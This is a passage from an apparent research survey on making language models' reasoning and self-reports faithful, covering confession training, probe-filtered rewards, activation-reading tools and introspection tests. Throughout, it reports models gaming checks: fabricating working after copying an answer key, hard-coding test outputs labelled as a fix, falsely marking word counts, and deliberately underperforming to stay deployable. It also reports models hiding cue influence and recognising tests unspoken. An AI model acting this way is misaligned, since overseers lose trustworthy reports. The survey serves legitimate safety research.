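Karvonen and colleagues found that training on labels from varied, everyday behaviour carried over better. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict the effects of edits like the renamed parameters. Both models also became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, though the training hadn't targeted hints. On all the held-out everyday questions, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript, so the training gave them no clear advantage over a capable outside model.

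Training the same models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On everyday behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A timeline is an open-ended explanation, so good performance on yes-or-no questions isn't enough to show that a model's timelines are faithful.

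Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, studied whether training on one style of explanation improves others. Suppose a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative. It can name the most important word ("hate"), blank that word out of the sentence, or rewrite the sentence to reverse the classification ("I love waking up early"). To create the labels, they removed each word w in turn and chose the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer ŷ:

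influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

An explanation passed their test if editing the text accordingly changed the model's answer. These are the results for a model with 13 billion parameters on short social media posts:

| Style | Before training | After training | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Rewrite the sentence | 30.3% | 59.5% | 43.5% |

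The scores for naming and blanking out look low because removing one word often can't change the answer. Even the labels, which mark the most influential word, pass only 30.4% of the time, so the trained model isn't far below the best possible result.

Training on one style generally improved the others. A model that had learned only to name the word also became better at blanking it out and at rewriting the sentence. All three depend on finding an influential word, so the model may have learned one skill usable in several formats. Transfer to new tasks was weaker, and only naming improved consistently. A model trained on the posts gained 7.2 and 4.4 points on naming when it explained its answers on two other tasks.

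### One label, several possible timelines

Counterfactual labels identify inputs that made a difference, but they don't reveal the order of the steps inside the model. Suppose a model answers B when the prompt includes the hint "B" and A when it doesn't. At least three processes could produce these answers:

- The model adopts B from the hint and never works on the question.
- It works out A, then notices the hint and switches to B.
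- It considers A and B in parallel, and the hint decides between them.

All three receive the same label, "would change to A", although each requires a different timeline. The doughnut example is ambiguous in the same way. The model's answer without the user's opinion is evidence that it deferred to her, but not that it first reached its own judgement and then changed it. Training could also have taught the model to reason in that order.

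Testing more prompts helps distinguish two processes, f and g, only if they give different answers to some of the prompts. If f(x) = g(x) for every input x, every counterfactual label for f is also correct for g. A model trained on these labels could therefore still falsely say that it added 36 and 59 by carrying.

Even a correct claim that the answer would have been the same without an input can mislead readers about how the model reached that answer. In the hint tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the cases with no effect are those in which the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. Removing the hint doesn't change the answer, but when the hint was present, the model may have copied it without working on the question. Similarly, if two hints both suggest B, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so the labels would imply that neither mattered.

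Karvonen and colleagues define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not internal computation, and *Introspective Coupling* includes a similar disclaimer. Pres and colleagues also treat "I would refuse this request but not that one" as a different kind of self-description from an account of what activation patching would do.

A counterfactual label can still rule out some timelines. If removing the hint changes the answer from B to A, the model can't have settled on B before the hint had any influence, so a report that it did is false. To tell which of the three remaining processes occurred, researchers would have to look for A in the activations while the hint is present and test whether the model used it.

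## Rewarding reasoning and reports for being faithful

Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct explanation for the model to copy, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for whatever the model writes. Reinforcement learning can therefore use questions for which nobody has the right explanation, but the result depends on what the score measures.

Some researchers try to train models so that the text of the chain of thought tracks the computation behind the answer. Others leave the reasoning alone and reward the accuracy of a separate report that the model writes after its answer. A reasoning timeline is a separate report, but it would be much easier to write if the chain of thought were already faithful, because the model could reread and summarise it.

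### What a judge rewards when it sees only the text

Suppose a prompt contains a maths problem and an answer key that the model must not use. The model gets the right answer 60% of the time by working it out and every time by copying. A judge gives one point for a right answer and deducts half a point if it knows that the model used the key. The last column adds a separate score, which depends only on whether the model's account of what it did is true. These are the average scores in this invented example:

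| What the model does | Judge reads only the text | Judge also knows if the model used the key | Separate score for a true account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer and shows its working | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Copies the answer and admits it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Copies the answer and makes up some working | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The judge that is given only the text gives its highest score to made-up working, because it can't distinguish this from an honest solution. Training on its scores would make such responses more common. A judge that is told about the key removes this advantage, but it gives the same score whether a response admits the copying or hides it. Its scores discourage cheating, but encouraging honesty about cheating requires a separate score.

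Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested a very similar case in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each problem, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

The rise in accuracy overstates the problem, because picking the best of 16 also helped when the book contained an unrelated solution. The benefit of having the right solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. The other task gives clearer evidence. The model had to fill in a pronoun in sentences that mentioned a profession, without relying on stereotypes. Picking the best of 16 raised the effect of the profession on stereotyped answers from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgements rose only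 from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model more information. If removing the forbidden cue changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used the cue. The better of their two rules for adding the sentence closed 41% of the gap between responses with and without the cue on the algebra problems and 71% on the pronouns. Training the model with the resulting reward model scores helped a lot on pronouns but only a little on algebra.

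Chua and Evans found the same preference in GPT-4o. Acting as a reward model, it scored a response that hid a cue's influence above one that disclosed it in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on which model had written the responses. Always choosing the shorter response favoured the one that hid the influence in 69% to 82% of cases, presumably because disclosure adds words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this preference for plausible explanations "faithfulness bias".

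### ProFIL: withholding rewards from padded reasoning

Parekh and Goyal score the reasoning with a probe instead of a judge that reads the text. Their method, ProFIL (Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning), targets padding, the text a model writes after its answer is already recoverable. It works as follows:

1. Collect chains of thought from the original model and force an answer after every step.
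2. Label each step after the first correct forced answer 1, and all other steps 0.
3. Train a probe to predict these labels from the original model's activations, then freeze the probe and a copy of the model.
4. During reinforcement learning, have the model in training attempt each question eight times, and check each final answer.
5. Run the text of each attempt through the frozen copy and average the probe's scores across the steps.
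6. Withhold the reward from any attempt whose average reaches a threshold.

Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p̄ the average probe score, and τ the threshold. The filtered reward is

r̃ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares the attempts at the same question with each other. It gives each attempt an advantage, A, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards it or away from it. Leaving out a small constant for numerical stability,

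A = (r̃ − μ) / σ if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r̃ across all the attempts. Here is an invented example with four attempts and τ = 0.5:

| Attempt | Correct? | p̄ | A without the filter | r̃ | A with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.2 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | no | 0.7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

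The model no longer learns from attempt 2, which is correct but padded. Because of the filter, training also no longer pushes the model away from attempt 4, which is wrong and padded. If every correct attempt at a question is padded, the model learns nothing from that question.

Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with the same training without the filter, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. "Padded" is the share of responses that the probe scored at 0.9 or more. On the tool-use task, it is the average share of planning blocks within a response. Accuracy is measured on greedy answers, in which the model always picks its most likely next token.

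| Task | Padded, no filter | Padded, ProFIL | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.006 | 0.000 | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 0.267 | 0.076 | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 0.527 | 0.468 | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 0.016 | 0.008 | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Only the programming result is strong evidence of less padding. Padded responses fell from 35 to 10 out of 131 in that test. Parekh and Goyal report a fall of about 100% for school maths, but this was from three responses to none out of 500. For general knowledge, the number fell from eight to four. The tool-use test had only 68 examples, and the confidence intervals overlap.

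ProFIL may have made the model worse at programming. In their main results, Parekh and Goyal report a rise in accuracy from 30% to 37%, but these are the highest accuracies each model reached during training, measured on sampled answers. At the end of training, greedy decoding produced 24 correct programs with ProFIL and 28 without it. A difference of four could easily be chance, and they trained each version only once. But there is a reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because a filter against padding withholds rewards from many correct answers. Without the filter, the third of responses with the most padding were correct about 33% of the time, and the third with the least only about 9%.

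Parekh and Goyal trained another model with a simple length penalty, a small deduction for every character that came to about 0.3 points for a typical response. Its programming responses were 8% shorter than the unfiltered model's, while ProFIL's were only 4% shorter. Unlike ProFIL, though, the length penalty raised the padded share, from 0.267 to 0.374. It seems to have cut useful reasoning along with padding, though a stronger penalty might have had a different effect.

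Much of the padding repeated a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation". These repeated sections appeared in 72% of the unfiltered model's heavily padded responses, 3% of its unpadded ones, and none of ProFIL's.

With ProFIL, the reasoning ends closer to the point where the answer became recoverable, which helps someone reading the text as a timeline. ProFIL doesn't make the earlier steps more faithful in the causal sense, and it still misses padding that follows a wrong answer.

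### Making the answer depend on the text

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, address the causal sense more directly. Information can travel from the prompt P to the answer A through the chain of thought C, or it can bypass the chain. They set three conditions for a faithful chain:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
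- **Completeness:** once you know the chain, the prompt tells you almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

They estimate how much information bypasses the chain from gradients. If gₜ is how sensitive the model's loss on the answer is to a small change in token t, the prompt's share of the total sensitivity is

Σ gₜ over prompt tokens / Σ gₜ over all tokens

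A lower share suggests that less information bypasses the chain. As a check, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two models correctly, but a measure based on hiding the chain from the answer ranked them in the wrong order. Two models are too few to show that any of these measures is reliable.

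Their four training methods keep the ordinary reward for a correct answer and change how the model learns from it. The update mask prevents the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the algorithm computes the weight changes, so the answer can draw on the prompt only through the chain of thought. CoT Gradient runs the model normally but lets only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight changes. FACT disturbs the prompt's activations during the update so that the model learns not to rely on them directly. The gradient mask blocks only the learning signal between the answer and the prompt.

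In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained models from Google's Gemma family to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests they could see. All the models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never contained the table. It often did after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, but the gradient mask did not help.

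The methods made the cheating visible but didn't stop it or make the models describe it honestly. In the published example, the chains contain the table of expected outputs, labeled as a "corrected version" of the program. A reader who trusted that label would miss the cheating.

CoT Gradient also affected whether models' reasoning reflected a kind of cue that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems, then added wrong hints during testing. Models trained with and without CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the chains that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly, whereas this rate fell during ordinary training.

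A chain can meet all three conditions without showing how the model reached its answer. For example, a chain that consists only of "The answer is 12" determines the answer, leaves the prompt with no further information to add, and would change the answer if someone edited it. Training on information flow can therefore make the text part of the cause of the answer while the steps that produced the text stay hidden.

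### Paying for dependence on the reasoning

A more direct approach is to pay the model extra when its decision depends on its reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with Qwen3-8B. The model followed a group conversation and had to decide at various points whether to speak or stay silent. Their reward was

r = 1 + λ · dep if the decision is correct, and 0 otherwise

Here dep is 1 if the decision after the full chain differs from the decision after only part of it, and λ is 0.3. A correct decision therefore gets a reward of 1.3 if it depends on the rest of the chain and 1 if it doesn't.

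The reward did not make the model's decisions depend more on what its reasoning says. Mendi and Bent measured this dependence by damaging the chain of reasoning in two ways. In the original model, cutting the chain in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Keeping the first half of the reasoning therefore preserved 12.6 percentage points more decisions than filler did. After training with the bonus, this difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three separate runs. In three runs without the bonus, it was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. All six runs were below the original model's 12.6, and the runs without the bonus differed from one another by more than the averages of the two groups did.

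The problem was how dep was defined. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-8B spoke at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the times when it should have stayed silent. Damaging the chain moved it back towards this behavior. The model could therefore earn the bonus for correctly staying silent just because it needed some reasoning text, whatever that text said. Mendi and Bent suggest basing future rewards on a comparison that controls for this.

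Even with that correction, the bonus would distort a timeline. A model that reaches the right decision in the first half of its chain gets no bonus, so it is rewarded for deciding late, or for withholding the decisive consideration until late, even on easy questions.

### Confessions: a separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to reward a separate report. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, it received a new instruction to write a "confession" listing the instructions it should have followed, assessing whether it had followed each one, and noting any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored only the confession, and this score never affected the reward for the answer. The model could therefore cheat on a task, keep the reward for cheating, and earn another for admitting it, as in the last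 column of the answer-key example.

In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence although the counts were wrong, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that a model broke an instruction and did not confess averaged 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all responses, not of violations. If a model broke instructions in 20% of its responses, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

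Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly is usually an easier way to earn the confession judge's reward than fooling the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling its judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. If the model can then show exactly how it cheated, and this convinces the confession judge more than 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more on average than a lie that works half the time.

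OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions in the word-count task. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, and its true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its failures. This is good evidence for the argument in a case where the judge can check an admission by counting words.

The argument is much weaker for a report that denies any wrongdoing, since confirming that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the original answer. It is weaker still for a timeline. A judge can easily check "I labelled this sentence 12, but it has 14 words" against the text, but without access to activations it has no easy way to check "I estimated the sum while looking up its last digit", and it would probably find a claim that the model carried digits at least as convincing. OpenAI also attributes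 most missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as a model not realising that it had made a mistake. When models report on their internal steps, they may usually not know what happened, and rewarding honesty can't give them that information.

### What confession training changes

In follow-up tests of a newer version, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the behaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

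One apparent exception was a test in which the model was told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. A timeline with the same omission would show that the model submitted wrong answers but not why.

Confessions were also less useful for revealing the influence of hints and biases. On many of these tests, a monitor that read the model's confession did worse than one that read its chain of thought. Barak and colleagues point out that the tests are a poor match for the confessions, which were trained to report wrongdoing rather than influences. The tests are a closer match for what a timeline should contain.

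A confessing model may have an advantage over an outside monitor because it can attend to activations left over from its original answer. Barak and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. If the two were equally accurate, the confessions would give no evidence of privileged access.

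Admissions can be false too. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted misbehaviour confessed in detail to harmful goals, and the details depended largely on how the question was worded. Neither study tested OpenAI's confession-trained model, but both show why a reward must penalise false admissions as well as false denials.

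Training a model to confess also changes the weights it uses for its ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a separate adapter to report honestly and switching it off while the model answers. Training the adapter therefore can't change the behaviour it reports on.

### Scoring reports against a known fact

Some rewards don't depend on a judge's opinion of the report. Cheah and colleagues trained models to mention inserted words that had changed their answers. They gave an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentioned a word that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half the examples contained an influential word, so a model that always mentioned the inserted word, or never did, would average 0.5.

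This reward penalises both kinds of false report, and the score comes from an experiment on the model. But it covers only one fact per explanation, and the models learned to write shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the word. Cheah and colleagues suggest that the models were avoiding the risk of a false mention, and warn that shorter explanations may leave out context that a human overseer needs. A timeline rewarded this way might become accurate by including very little.

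Emil Ryd, whose fine-tuned models played chess but couldn't explain their moves, ends *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* with a proposal that would score a fuller explanation:

1. Start with a model that has learned to give chess moves without reasoning, and confirm that it explains them badly.
2. Train it to explain its moves, using a judge that knows the position and checks what the model says about the board and the effects of the move.
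3. Test it on unrelated introspection tasks, such as those that researchers use to evaluate tools for reading activations.

Ryd did not carry out the proposal in the post. The judge would catch false claims about the board, such as a reference to a knight that isn't there, but it couldn't tell which of several true statements explained the model's choice of move. If a move both attacks a queen and protects a pawn, the judge would accept either reason, even if the model chose the move because it had seen similar positions in training. Ryd acknowledges that the method assumes the readable explanation is the model's actual reasoning, and that this isn't obvious.

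The last step of the proposal is therefore the most informative. If training on chess explanations made the model better at reporting other things, such as an injected concept, it would probably have learned something more general than how to talk about chess. A useful control would use the same judge to train a second model to explain the first model's moves. If the second model improved as much on the introspection tasks, the first model's improvement would have come from practice at explaining rather than from examining its own reasoning.

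Ryd's Subtracted Table Lookup task would allow a stricter judge. The model has to find two numbers and subtract them, so the judge could check all three intermediate values. But the model could work out these values afterwards from the tables in the prompt, so a correct report wouldn't prove that the model had access to its earlier computation.

A commenter on the post suggested rewarding explanations that help an untrained copy of the model reach the same answer. Another pointed out that the model could include the answer in its explanation. To prevent this, the model could write one set of instructions for all questions without seeing any particular one. Good instructions for the lookup task would have to mention subtraction, so this would test whether the model can state the rule, but not whether it can report what it did on a particular question.

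### When a check becomes a reward

A faithfulness check is useful because its score usually tracks faithfulness. Training a model to score well can weaken that connection, since the model may find ways to improve its score without becoming more faithful. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought learned to write reasoning that misled the monitor.

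Parekh and Goyal designed ProFIL with this risk in mind. The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can lower the probe's score only by changing its text, not by changing how it represents padding internally. It might still learn to write padding that the probe doesn't detect.

To check whether this had happened, they forced answers at each step of new programming responses and used the results as fresh labels. The probe separated padded from unpadded responses perfectly before, during and after training, scoring 1.000 where guessing would score 0.5. This is reassuring but a little odd, because the same probe had scored only 0.928 on held-out examples from the original model, and they don't explain the improvement. Few padded responses were probably left after training, which would also make a perfect score easier to achieve.

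Other checks gave similar results. A new probe, trained on the updated model's activations, measured a padded share of 0.290 without the filter and 0.069 with it, close to the original probe's 0.267 and 0.076. GPT-4.1, which saw no probe scores, rated 49% of the unfiltered model's programming responses as faithful and 73% of the ProFIL model's. A second judge, which compared pairs of responses, rated the unfiltered one as more padded in only 57% of programming pairs, but in 71% of school maths pairs, where the probe had detected almost no padding. This judge and the probe probably don't measure quite the same thing.

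Parekh and Goyal also tried to reduce padding by adding a vector to the activations while the model was writing, and report that no strength of the vector matched ProFIL's 0.076. But in that comparison the score was already 0.080 without the vector, far below the 0.267 they report elsewhere for the unfiltered model. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether ProFIL's improvement was genuine.

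The probe showed no clear sign of failing, but the evidence comes mostly from one training run on one programming task. Longer training would give a model more opportunity to learn behavior that the probe misses. Anyone who trains timelines with such a reward should hold out at least one different kind of check from training. For example, if forced answers determine the reward for reporting when the answer became fixed, activation patching could test whether the reported steps affected the answer.

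## Checking a trained report against the internal process

A model trained on measurements of its own internals needs to be checked with a different kind of method from the one used in training, as does a model trained with a reward. For example, if forced answering supplied the training labels for when an answer became fixed, a lucky early guess would be labeled as a settled answer. The model would learn to report such guesses as settled, and a test that also used forced answering would score those reports as correct.

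The evidence for a trained report's faithfulness should come from a different method than the one used to label the training data, or from changing the model's internal state after training. Testing on held-out examples isn't enough if their labels come from the same procedure as the training labels.

### Natural language autoencoders

One candidate for such a method is a tool that reads an activation and describes it in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic that needs no labels for what each activation means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and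 tries to rebuild the activation. The training minimises the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L = 𝔼[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / 𝔼[‖h − h̄‖²]

If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The reconstructor is trained with supervised learning. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

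A description can score well without being readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting far from this style. The FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

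An NLA can help to check a timeline, but its descriptions are also trained reports about a model's internals, so they need checking themselves.

### What the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three models, though some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying properties of the text rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests measure progress in training, not whether NLAs provide information that the text doesn't.

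They also checked the descriptions for hidden codes between the two copies. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

One NLA case study is close to a reasoning timeline. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that result. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this order. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

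Researchers can also use the descriptions to intervene on the model. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This change in output, rather than the reconstruction score, shows that the described state influenced the rhyme.

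### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each Claude Opus 4.6 response to look for suspicions of being tested that the model hadn't written down. They counted a response as showing awareness if at least one of the NLA's descriptions referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this criterion, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

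Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the rate as 26% on a well-known programming benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they added a vector representing being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them.

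Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark could respond the same way. This is a good objection to the comparison with real conversations and to the rewritten prompts. The added vector is better evidence, because the researchers derived it from prompts about being tested. But if they put the idea of a test into the activations, any accurate reader should find it there, whether or not the model already believed it was being tested.

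The measure also missed suspicions in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer. The model wrote them down more often than the NLA detected them. The random tokens often fell elsewhere in the response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. An NLA's failure to detect a thought is therefore weak evidence that the thought was absent.

### False claims in the descriptions

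Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and look for other evidence before they trust a finding.

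These checks cover claims about the input text, but a timeline needs claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One test gave a second model only the description and had it pick the text's true continuation from ten options. Another test split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text:

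| Model that the NLA reads | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column probably overstates the errors. A correct description of a word the model was about to write would count as unsupported, because the word isn't in the text yet. But many of the claims are plainly wrong. One text gave a singer's real name, and the NLA correctly identified that the passage was about a real name but gave three different false names.

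### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

If true claims helped the reconstructor more than false ones, training should gradually remove the false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. However, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. A different reward slowed the increase, but 61% to 73% of the claims still had no support in the text.

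The clearest evidence comes from *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026). Zhang and Turner initialized a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5 7B on entirely implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

So a good reconstruction doesn't imply a true description. Šekrst and Geld explain that a description needs only to identify the activation, which it can do without correctly describing what the activation does. In their example, a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to identify the activation, the added explanation doesn't affect the score, whether it is true or false.

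The same could happen with 36 + 59. One activation might be described as "a sum near 92, waiting for its last digit" or as "the 1 is carried, and a number in the nineties comes next". A reconstructor could learn to rebuild the activation equally well from either description, though only the first fits the traced computation. A high FVE shows that the text contains information about the activation, but not that any particular sentence in it is true.

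### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) inserted activations into a copy of the model under study and trained the copy on about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered the model's instructions, simple properties of a text, and the words just before or after the text the activation came from.

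The oracles also recovered some secrets from models that had learned to keep them. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading a model's internals. The word wasn't in the text, so the oracle couldn't have found it by rereading the prompt. It also hadn't been trained on activations from models with secrets.

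When checking a timeline, an auditor can ask an oracle about a particular step, such as which two numbers the model found, whereas an NLA may not mention them. But the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider unprompted descriptions stronger evidence for this reason, and they found that simple rewording could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and presented the two options in both orders to cancel out any preference for one position.

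*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems. Oracles invent details, give answers too vague to test, and sometimes reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, as any outside reader could. Better training data reduced the first two problems, but oracles still hallucinate often. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree helps, though it can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. It was right 94.3% of the time in the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but those were only 19.4% of all cases.

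Both tools may also be less useful for ordinary behaviour than for planted secrets. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an oracle or an NLA than with the transcript alone. The tools sometimes revealed something useful and sometimes misled Claude.

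### Changing the state and asking again

A report and a tool could agree by coincidence, or because both reflect the wording of the prompt. A causal check changes the internal state while keeping the text the same, and tests whether the report changes to match.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, checked a model's numerical self-reports against its activations. They had Llama 3.2 3B hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At each turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and compared the rating with a probe's reading from just before the question. They built each probe by subtracting the model's activations under one instruction, such as "sad", from those under its opposite, such as "happy". The labels are names for directions in the activations, and Martorell and Bianchi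 don't claim that the model feels anything.

The model usually wrote the same one or two numbers, so they calculated an average from the probability of every digit:

expected rating = Σ i · P(i), for i from 0 to 9

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the expected rating is 7.4. These expected ratings correlated with the probes' readings at 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the concept. Random directions of the same size showed no significant correlation. A user who sees only the written digit would get much less information than these correlations suggest.

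Next they added each concept's direction to the activations at several strengths, both positive and negative. All four ratings moved as expected. Three shifted by 1.5 to 3.2 points over the full range of strengths, and the fourth, impulsivity, shifted less. Since the conversations were the same, the ratings couldn't have come from the text alone.

This is good evidence that the state affects the report, but the added direction might also push the model towards certain digits even if the model isn't drawing on its earlier state. A stricter test would remove the direction before asking for the rating, much as Lederman and Mahowald stopped some injections before the model replied.

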